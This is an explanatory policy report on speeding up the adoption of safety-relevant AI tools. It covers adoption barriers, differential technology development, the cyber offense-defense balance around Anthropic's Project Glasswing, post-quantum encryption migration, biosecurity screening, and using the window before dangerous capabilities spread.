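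These explanations can all be partly true. To separate them, researchers would have to observe operations instead of relying on hospitals' reports. If teams that carried out every check had fewer deaths than similar teams that only signed the form, poor use was the problem. If they didn't, the checklist was probably less effective than it first seemed.

### Comparing effect, cost and time

| Measure | Effect | Main cost | Time | Evidence |
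|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farmers by their social ties, Malawi | Adoption 3–4 points higher than when extension workers chose | Surveying social ties | 2–3 years | Random assignment, 200 villages |
| Consulting, India | Productivity up 17% | About $250,000 per plant at market rates | 1 year | Random assignment, 17 firms |
| Management training, Italy | Better performance for at least 15 years | Trips to the United States | Gains tracked for 15 years | Budget cut, not random |
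| Payments to workers, Pakistan | Significantly more adoption | About a month's earnings for each of two workers | Offered after 15 months of low use | Random assignment, a few dozen firms |
| Mandatory checklist, Ontario | No significant change in deaths or complications | Staff time | First 3 months | Before and after, 101 hospitals |

We can't rank these measures by effect, because higher adoption and higher productivity are different kinds of gain, but their costs are easier to compare. The payments in Pakistan were by far the cheapest per firm, but the researchers had first spent more than a year discovering the problem that the payments solved. Offering the Indian managers a month's pay would probably have achieved little, because they didn't know what to change.

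The most informative comparisons are within a single study, where the technology and the kind of firm stay the same. In India, firms given only a diagnosis left the harder practices mostly unused, and help with carrying them out led firms to adopt more of them. In Pakistan, giving firms the tool and showing them how it worked did little to increase adoption until the researchers also paid the people who had to use it. Both studies suggest that a short demonstration is often not enough, even when the technology is clearly worth having. Hybrid corn partly fits this pattern. Farmers could try it cheaply on half their land, but seed companies still took years to convince many of them.

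## What could shorten the lag for safety-relevant AI tools?

By October 2025, the British tool Consult could sort consultation responses at least as well as people, but the government doesn't plan to roll it out more widely until 2027. Writing the software faster would save little time for a tool like this. An organization could save more time on approval, data and working practices, and it can start on some of these before the tool exists.

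Forethought makes the fullest case that people can deliberately speed up particular AI tools. It suggests working on task data and tests, the software around a model, computing power, and obstacles unrelated to AI.

### Task data and tests

Developers improve an AI system at a task by training it on examples or grading its attempts, but good examples and grades are scarce for many safety-relevant tasks. Forethought suggests collecting records of known mistakes so that developers can build assistants that help decision-makers avoid repeating them. Researchers could also save their working notes and conversations, since finished papers leave out most of how the work was done.

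A good test can let a system improve without human graders. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself, because the rules determine who has won. Negotiation has no such rules, but a test designer could invent a buyer and a seller, give each a secret limit, and check whether a negotiation tool finds a price that suits both. The tool might still fail with real people, who often don't know their own limits.

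A test might also speed up AI in general, because a system trained to forecast wars may get better at other kinds of reasoning. Forethought accepts this and recommends choosing tests with little spillover. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that the risk varies by tool. Negotiation tools are peripheral to AI research, so they would affect its pace mainly by attracting investment or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and these effects partly cancel out. Automating research in one field could do much more to speed up AI elsewhere. For such tools, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the harm of having less time to prepare for advanced AI. It doesn't estimate either, so the objection is unresolved for automated research.

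### The software around a model

*Scaffolding* is software that helps a model do a job, for example by letting it search the web, dividing the work into steps and checking its drafts. It can be quick to build. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker spent about a month refining a program that searches the web and X, decides whether there is enough evidence for a note, writes one and filters out weak drafts. They also published the code and prompts, so others can build on them.

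The next model may make such work obsolete. If a team spends two months building scaffolding, and a model that doesn't need it comes out four months after they finish, users get four months of benefit. Had the scaffolding taken six months to build, they would have got none. Forethought replies that even a short benefit can be worth the effort if it comes at a critical time, or if the tool produces data that later tools can use. It also suggests working more on things that outlast a particular model, such as good datasets.

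Redbox, the British government's AI assistant, is evidence both for building tools early and for waiting. Commercial products overtook it, but its engineers could reuse what they had learned. Forethought also accepts that it is sometimes better to wait for a later model that can do the work with less effort.

### Computing power

Forethought expects that, as AI systems do more research, the allocation of computing power will determine which applications improve fastest. A company could then change its research priorities by moving computing power between projects, without hiring anyone. Forethought therefore wants to persuade company leaders and governments to reserve some computing power for safety-relevant tools.

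Outsiders have less control over this than over the other three. A foundation can pay for a dataset without a company's permission, but it can't redirect the company's chips. For some existing tools, computing power isn't the obstacle. The AI forecast described earlier costs $8, so a ministry could buy 1,000 of them for $8,000.

### Access, trust and approval

Sometimes it helps most to improve an interface, a tool's reputation or an institution's readiness to use it. Li and Bakker's experiment shows how much access can matter. At the time, X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while volunteers could write a note at any time. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's.

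Late notes get fewer ratings, and X's scoring system tends to give lower scores to notes with few ratings. The median AI note had 22 ratings, while the median human note had 51. Only 13% of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts. But when Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18). Earlier access might therefore have helped more than a better model. X may have had good reasons for the rule, since volunteers can rate only a limited number of notes.

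Vaintrob recommends that governments use standard contract terms, buy systems that have already passed checks more quickly, and separate low-risk uses more clearly from high-risk ones. She also suggests letting agencies rely on each other's approvals. If ten agencies each spend nine months approving the same tool, that is 90 months of work. If nine of them instead accept the first agency's assessment and spend a month each on local checks, the total falls to 18 months. But a mistake in the first assessment could then affect all ten agencies.

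Sourbut (2026), in *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists*, recommends that developers choose a large or influential audience, find out where its reasoning goes wrong, and only then decide what software would help. He warns them against starting with what they could ask an AI to do. Following this advice might have kept some earlier forecasting projects from producing accurate probabilities that no decision-maker had asked for.

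### Could tools really arrive years earlier?

Forethought thinks outside effort could bring obviously profitable or fashionable applications forward by only weeks or a few months, but could bring those that are less profitable or harder to imagine forward by "many months or even years".

Forethought argues that someone who funds a neglected tool should be able to bring it forward, because money and talent are still flowing into AI, which suggests that investors haven't yet taken all the good opportunities. It supports this with reasoning and examples, not measurements. The argument is plausible, but we can't tell from it whether a tool would arrive three months or three years sooner. Forethought nevertheless recommends that around 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such tools now, which is a large shift to base on an unmeasured effect.

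One objection to funding such tools is that the market will supply useful ones anyway, and a funder might even displace a company that was about to build the same thing. Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to respond, and that funders can choose tools with little commercial appeal. The objection is convincing for general office assistants, as Redbox's fate suggests, but much weaker for an AI treaty inspector, which might have only a few governments as customers.

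Large programs can speed up adoption by years. The advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine may have saved almost five years but cost $1.5 billion. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their technology forward by at least a decade. He considers them poor examples because they used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

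He prefers solar power, whose price fell by about 20% each time the total quantity sold doubled. After ten doublings, a panel would cost about 11% of the original price (0.8¹⁰), so early purchases can make later ones cheaper. An AI tool might improve with use in a similar way, but only if its developers find out how well it performed, which is easier for fact-checking than for diplomacy.

### What have current programs achieved?

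The Future of Life Foundation's 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* supported people working on epistemic and coordination tools in the summer and autumn of 2025. Fellows received $25,000 to $50,000 each to plan and build pilot projects. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, but the organizers were unsure whether to hold another fellowship.

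That is a reasonable result for 12 weeks, but continued funding shows that the funder likes a project, not that anyone has adopted the tools. The foundation also isn't an independent source of support for Forethought's argument, because it funded the work of Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote Forethought's paper with Vaintrob. A future fellowship could provide better evidence by choosing at random among applicants who narrowly qualified, then comparing how many people use the accepted and rejected applicants' tools two years later.

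Other efforts are at an earlier stage. *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2026) describes a plan to create organizations that would tackle neglected problems in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. In February 2026, Atlas was still recruiting and raising money for the plan. Forethought's detailed designs for epistemic and coordination tools date from February and April 2026, according to Sourbut's list of posts.

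A political party may be able to adopt a tool faster than a ministry because it can decide for itself how to consult people. *Supercooperation* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on a workshop in Seoul, describes a Japanese party, Team Mirai, that collects citizens' problems through an AI chatbot and turns the conversations into law. A party still has to persuade a parliament to pass anything.

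Government teams have a mixed record. Britain's AI incubator built a good tool, Consult, but couldn't prevent a long wait for its rollout. The best evidence for any current program comes from the workshops that taught startups where to use AI. A similar experiment in government offices would be especially useful.

### An illustrative schedule

Suppose AI models become good enough for a task today, but an agency takes 36 months to start using a tool for that task in its decisions. The figures below are invented to illustrate where time could be saved.

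| Step | Usual time (months) | Time after the changes (months) | Saving (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the product | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Approval | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Preparing data | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Redesigning the process | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 36 | 10.5 | 25.5 |

Approval and data preparation add no delay in the third column because the agency finishes them before the models are ready. This saves 15 months, while halving the time to build the product saves only 3. Even if AI could build the product instantly, the agency would still wait 30 months without the other changes.

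Saving 15 months is the best case. An agency can approve a supplier, a contract and a secure computer system in advance, but it can't test a product before it exists. If three months of the approval have to wait for the finished product, early preparation saves 12 months instead of 15.

The steps may also overlap. If the agency already prepares its data while it waits for approval, the usual total is 30 months, and finishing the data early saves no time. The agency saves 9 months only if it also finishes the approval early. An agency should find out which step is delaying the others before it spends money on any of them.

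Hasty use could do harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. Starting approval earlier doesn't make it less thorough, because the agency still spends nine months on it. Halving the redesign time is riskier. It is reasonable if experienced advisers help staff avoid mistakes, but not if the agency skips testing or drops routines that work.

Vaintrob also warns that agencies will abandon burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most. She therefore favors a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, and proposes preparing teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow in an emergency. Such a team could help an agency avoid a bad purchase, but it couldn't quickly organize years of neglected records.

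### Matching remedies to barriers

| Barrier | Past remedy | Present attempt or proposal | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't tell whether the tool works | Trials of hybrid corn on part of a farm | Contests between AI and professional forecasters | Good on accuracy, but no evidence that the contests increase adoption |
| Few customers will pay | A promise to buy a vaccine | The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship | Moderate for the vaccine, none yet for the fellowship |
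| Approval is slow | An established authority vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates | Vaintrob's proposal to share approvals among agencies | Suggestive for the certificates, none for the proposal |
| Records are hard to share | A law against blocking the exchange of health records | Vaintrob's proposal for common data standards | Weak, since sharing rose but there was no comparison group |
| Staff don't know what to reorganize | Consulting for Indian textile plants | Workshops on AI for startups | Strong for firms, untested in government |
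| Users lose by adopting | Payments to workers in Pakistan | Supervisors who give staff room to experiment | Moderate for the payments, anecdotal for the supervisors |
| Several parties have to accept | Standard sizes for shipping containers | Consultations run by trusted public bodies in Finland | Weak, since use has continued but nobody has tested why |

The evidence is strongest for private firms that can benefit from a tool on their own and weakest for coordination tools, where a funder can pay for excellent software but have no way to make rival governments use it.

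### Differential technological development

Speeding up a tool's adoption is only worthwhile if the tool reduces risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed *differential technological development* in 2002, wanted to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up beneficial ones, according to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). *Differential technology development*, a working paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, applies the idea to whole portfolios of technologies and cites low-emission energy as a case where people have already done this.

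Sandberg, one of that paper's coauthors, doubts that bans can hold back every dangerous technology forever. In the examples he reviews, bans worked best when a technology needed large, visible facilities or when few people wanted it, but none worked completely. If people will eventually develop a dangerous technology anyway, it matters whether protection against it comes first.

Developers can protect people from a risky technology by making it safer, as with locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. They can also limit its harm, as seat belts do in cars, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal. But a safeguard only helps if people use it properly. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons, was slow to introduce them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

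Forethought concentrates on speeding up good technologies because this meets less resistance and doesn't need everyone's agreement. For example, if ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of supporting a project, the chance that at least one does is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Sandberg sees this as an advantage for useful projects. But a harmful project that looks useful has the same 89% chance, so funders still need to judge projects well.

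### Can anyone tell which technologies are safe?

Nielsen's main criticism is that people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive. A missile shield protects a country, but it might also make that country more willing to attack first. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put superintelligence on a list of protective technologies.

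He doesn't conclude that the idea is useless. He recommends that independent people with different views regularly reassess each technology. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly, since a door lock is useful even if a determined burglar can break it.

Sandberg agrees that the approach works best for technologies whose effects are direct and easy to judge, and that it suits general-purpose technologies poorly. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is therefore a better candidate than a general forecasting service, which could help an invading army as well as a health ministry. Sourbut adds that better foresight can bring money and influence, which can then be used to improve foresight further. Giving a forecasting tool to many institutions at once might reduce the risk that one of them pulls ahead in this way, but it would also give more people a chance to misuse the tool.

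People also disagree about who should control protective technologies. Bostrom included surveillance among those that could reduce risk. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) proposes a version of the idea that favors defense but rejects tools that give central authorities more power. That would rule out a system that lets a government read everyone's messages, even if it caught some terrorists.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether defensive technology would be enough if governments left AI largely unregulated, because defenses would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction and one failure could be catastrophic. This is a strong objection to relying on defensive technology alone, but not a reason to delay a good defense against one danger. The paper also says the approach may avoid some risks.

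*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) comes close to the opposite view, because in its model faster science improves safety even if nobody chooses which technologies to speed up. Large organizations get new capabilities first and use them for defense, while small, dangerous groups get them *T* years later. If capabilities grow by a fraction *g* each year, the balance is:

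defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s/o) × (1 + g)^T

Here *s* and *o* are the shares of new capabilities that are useful for defense and offense. If these are equal and *T* is 20 years, the ratio is 1.49 when science grows by 2% a year and 2.19 when it grows by 4%, a rise of 47%. The model also covers the case where AI gives small groups immediate access to some of the newest capabilities. Faster science still helps in that case, but less. If the groups get half of the newest capabilities immediately, the same speedup raises the ratio by only 15%.

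The formula assumes that large organizations use new capabilities immediately, which governments rarely do. If governments take *L* years to adopt them, the exponent becomes T − L. Suppose governments take three years and dangerous groups get the same capabilities after one. The exponent is then −2, so the ratio is 0.44 if capabilities grow by 50% a year and 0.25 if they double every year. Faster progress makes the balance worse in this case. Cutting the governments' lag from three years to one would raise the ratio to 1 at either growth rate.

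## Can defenders put AI to use faster than attackers?

Cybersecurity has the best data on whether defenders or attackers are quicker to use AI, because companies publish many of the flaws they find in their software, and security firms record when attacks on those flaws begin. The field also had an unusual test in 2026, when Anthropic gave a model that was very good at finding such flaws only to selected defenders.

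### What each side needs

An attacker needs only one method that works and can try it without asking permission, while a defender has to protect every system. If an organization secures 99% of its 1,000 computers, an attacker can still target the other ten. Attackers can also use unreliable tools, because a failed attack usually does them little harm. A defensive tool that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network can do as much harm as an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that no standard methods exist for checking the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard for defenders to adopt them where reliability is essential.

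But defenders own the systems, so they can read code that outsiders never see, test a product before selling it, and remove a flaw from millions of computers with a single fix.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on European product-security law, cites 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. Once the defenders also had to keep the systems running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Twenty-three contests are too few to show that the sides were equal, but the defenders' lead depended on counting a patch as a success without those two requirements.

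### When more effort helps the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance can change as both sides invest more. One of their models concerns "zero days," which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't:

expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

*N* is the number of flaws in the defender's systems. *A* and *D* are the effort that the attacker and the defender put into searching, in units that find one flaw each on average. The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

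| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools for both give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker can find few that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in land warfare, where an army that can cover only half of a border leaves the other half open to attack. They doubt that the pattern holds for missile defense.

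The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. New software favors the attacker, because defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

Another assumption of the model is that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. Suppose instead that the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds. If each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can use 37.5 of them on average. If each side finds all 100, the attacker can use 50. At this rate of fixing, more effort by both sides always helps the attacker.

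### What a head start changes

Suppose attacks begin 5 days after a flaw is found, and half of the affected systems have a fix by day 30. The other half are exposed to attack for at least 25 days. If AI helps both sides find the flaw a year sooner, the attacks and the fixes both come a year sooner, and that half is still exposed for at least 25 days.

A *head start* lets defenders fix many systems before attacks begin instead of after. If defenders can use a capability 60 days before attackers have it, attacks begin 65 days after defenders get it. By then, half of the systems have had the fix for 35 days.

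In general, the half of the systems patched last are exposed for at least *m* − *a* − *h* days, where *m* is the number of days until half of the systems are patched, *a* is the attackers' delay and *h* is the head start. A negative result means half of the systems are patched before attacks begin.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw. If a company spends its 60-day head start writing the fix, and customers take another 30 days to install it, the half who install it later are again exposed for 25 days.

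| Case | Attacks begin | Half of systems patched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | Day 5 | Day 30 | Later half exposed for at least 25 days |
| Both sides find the flaw a year sooner | Day 5 | Day 30 | Later half exposed for at least 25 days |
| 60-day head start, fix installed quietly | Day 65 | Day 30 | Half are patched 35 days before attacks |
| 60-day head start, all spent writing the fix | Day 65 | Day 90 | Later half exposed for at least 25 days |

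A head start in finding flaws helps most when a company runs its own online service, because it can repair the service before outsiders know about the flaw. It helps a hospital less if the hospital has to test every update from its suppliers. Automatic updates narrow the difference, much as free automatic certificates brought encryption to website owners who hadn't asked for it.

### How fast are real attacks and repairs?

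Real users seem to patch more slowly than those in the example. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. At that pace, the slower half of users would be exposed for at least 82 days without a head start and at least 22 days with a 60-day head start.

Estimates of how soon attacks begin vary widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) gives a similar figure of 63% for 332 exploited flaws. But Heaton's *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (2026) reports that only 23% of 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalog of exploited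 vulnerabilities were confirmed as exploited within a week, and that the median was 272 days.

Part of the disagreement comes from when each source started counting. The government's catalog began in late 2021, so a flaw published in 2015 shows a gap of at least six years even if attackers used it immediately. CrowdSec's data cover less than two years, so they leave out flaws that attackers first use much later. Attackers seem to quickly exploit the new flaws they want while still using old ones that many people never patched.

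Attackers never use most flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tracked flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By the end of October 2026, there was evidence of attacks on 1.4% to 2.4% of them, depending on the group of companies. A defender who could predict which flaws attackers would use could safely postpone fixing most of the rest.

### What AI has found

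DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and the teams' AI systems had to find and fix them without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Marks Pivotal Inflection Point for Cyber Defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 77%, and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average task cost about $152.

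Anthropic launched a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organizations its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks these organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a previous Claude model.

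By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Outsiders can check very little of this. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 published flaws from all sources in 2026 and could attribute only 442 of them to Anthropic. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because companies often fix their own software without publishing each flaw or naming the tool that found it.

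Mosk offers better evidence because he used public records and a comparison group. He compared Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models, with 13 large American organizations that had early access. The American organizations more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Their disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose about two and a half times.

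The share of flaws that attackers used within a month also fell by about two-thirds, but this doesn't mean there were fewer attacks. Both before and after the launch, the companies with access disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months. If better tools raise the number of published flaws from 340 to 570, and attackers still use 6.5 of them, the share falls from 1.9% to 1.1%.

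Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit may also come later, because attackers had probably developed many of their summer 2026 methods before the launch. His data show when a company released a fix but not when customers installed it, so they can't show whether the software in use had become safer.

### Repair is slower than discovery

Companies with paid security staff kept up with the additional flaws, but many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software did not. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source projects shows where the work accumulates. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

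| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, some without outside review. Still, maintainers had patched only about 12% of what they had received, compared with 75 of 530 severe flaws, or 14%, in May. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained then that almost none had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't examine. Anthropic had already explained the low number by saying that the usual 90-day period for fixes had barely begun. That explanation is weaker six months later, although many of the reports went out only in the autumn.

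VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, and counts only 217 fixes to Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck counted the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck also treats a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as cases where Claude reported the same flaw twice.

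VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, as Cornelißen notes, but its complaint about the burden on maintainers is well supported. The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and includes flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly.

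Companies can fix flaws much faster when they use AI on their own code, because they can change it themselves, while an outsider has to persuade a busy volunteer maintainer to make the fix. Anthropic says customers of its security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model.

### Criminals can be slow too

Attackers also need skills, time and a way to profit, so a new capability doesn't immediately produce more attacks. Researchers often publish code that shows how to exploit a flaw, which makes attacks easier. Relative to other large non-Chinese companies, the number of flaws with such code rose by about two-thirds at the companies with early access, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The usual scoring system also rated the additional flaws as no less likely to be attacked than earlier ones. Mosk attributes this to attackers having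 limited capacity and choosing the most rewarding targets.

VulnCheck found attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws it attributes to Anthropic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing attack methods, and its effect on how often attacks happen is unknown.

This is only modest comfort. The attackers in Mosk's study didn't have Mythos Preview, so his results don't show how criminals would use a model of that strength. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Slow average adoption also holds attackers back less than defenders, because one capable group can attack thousands of organizations, while one well-run hospital can't protect others.

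### Replacing the world's encryption

Some defenses take decades even when experts agree on the danger. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. NIST's draft plan is to discourage the old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

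Switching to quantum-resistant encryption only after a quantum computer exists would be too late, because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital takes 9 years to switch, its records must stay secret for 10 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. Attackers could then read records the hospital sent between years 5 and 9, which should still be secret.

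Progress has been fastest where users don't have to do anything. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in *State of the Post-Quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that more than half of the human traffic to its network used quantum-resistant encryption. Browser makers and Cloudflare had switched it on for users. Replacing the digital signatures that prove a website's identity had barely begun, and old equipment that can't be updated will be an even harder problem.

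The new methods may also weaken before everyone has adopted them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results from an internal Claude model on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main new standards. One is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured versions of these problems far faster than earlier algorithms. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), three of the four papers reporting the results support the security of some lattice systems.

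In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack doesn't break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue the move. On 3 December, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

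American officials also urged a faster switch that week, because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat," according to The Record's report *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Organizations therefore have good reason to keep migrating while making it easy to change encryption methods again. A bank that can replace its encryption with a software update can fix a later weakness with little disruption, whereas one that has to buy new equipment each time could finish one migration just as the next becomes necessary.

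### Biology and disinformation

A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Biology also slows attackers, who need laboratory skills as well as information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

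Only about nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. The result gives reason to doubt that good answers on a biology test translate directly into laboratory success, but it can't show that today's models are safe.

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether an order contains a dangerous sequence. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do this voluntarily, and the consortium estimates that they have about 80% of the market. But a malicious customer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. American rules introduced in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that check orders, but in May 2025 an executive order called for officials to revise or replace those rules.

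Defenders have already had a small head start in nucleic acid screening. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could get past screening software. They warned the software's developers before publishing so that the developers had time to prepare updates. The updated software caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work, which reduced the danger but did not remove it.

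Defenders against disinformation can't install a fix for everyone in advance. Anyone can post a false story immediately, while even an AI-written Community Note on X has to wait for volunteers to rate it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) includes election manipulation among its examples of harms that society can avoid, defend against or repair. Election offices could prepare with little effort by no longer blocking automated fact-checkers from their websites.

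### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Within a couple of years, a model that once needed a huge data center may run on a laptop. Governments may be able to control who builds the largest models, but they will find it much harder to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone who might misuse it.

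Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare. Much of this preparation doesn't require AI. Infrastructure operators could improve their security, and governments could plan for recovery after an attack, monitor diseases and stockpile protective equipment. Developers could also build the newest AI capabilities into common defensive products.

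Her argument against trying to block access indefinitely is convincing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, though the need for enriched uranium made enforcement easier. AI has no bottleneck as easy to control once a capable model is cheap to run.

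It is less clear that the buffer is long enough. Mosk cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. That is enough time to install an urgent patch, which takes a median of 87 days, but far too little to replace a hospital's old computers or the world's encryption. Britain's consultation tool needs at least 26 months to get from its first evaluation to wide use.

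Toner recommends lengthening the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of dangerous capabilities, and better forecasts can let defenders start earlier. A year's warning would turn a buffer of four to seven months into 16 to 19 months of preparation. Toner accepts that the approach might fail if several threats arrive at once or AI advances very quickly. It isn't meant to deal with AI systems that escape human control.

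Project Glasswing resembles her proposal because it gave defenders a capability before attackers had it. So far it has shown that large companies can use such a head start to find and fix many more flaws, but it has not yet shown that attacks become less common.

### Who gets the head start?

Restricted access can leave smaller defenders behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes poorly funded organizations with old systems that face better-equipped attackers but can't use AI defenses themselves. Countries can be in the same position if they can't afford the best models or if another government blocks the export of those models. A country that has access now could also lose it later.

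Early access can also come with limits on what defenders may share. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected to contracts that could stop the project's partners from warning others about urgent risks.

Smaller organizations get some of the benefit indirectly. A clinic that uses Windows is safer when Microsoft fixes a flaw and the clinic installs the update. Independent researchers also moved to software that had received less attention. Mosk estimates that researchers who had worked only on the code of companies with early access reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the decline may have been the continuation of an earlier trend.

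Anthropic has also widened access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June. In October the company opened three levels of access to vetted security teams, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, reports that it also began a program with 11 firms for defenders of industrial systems.

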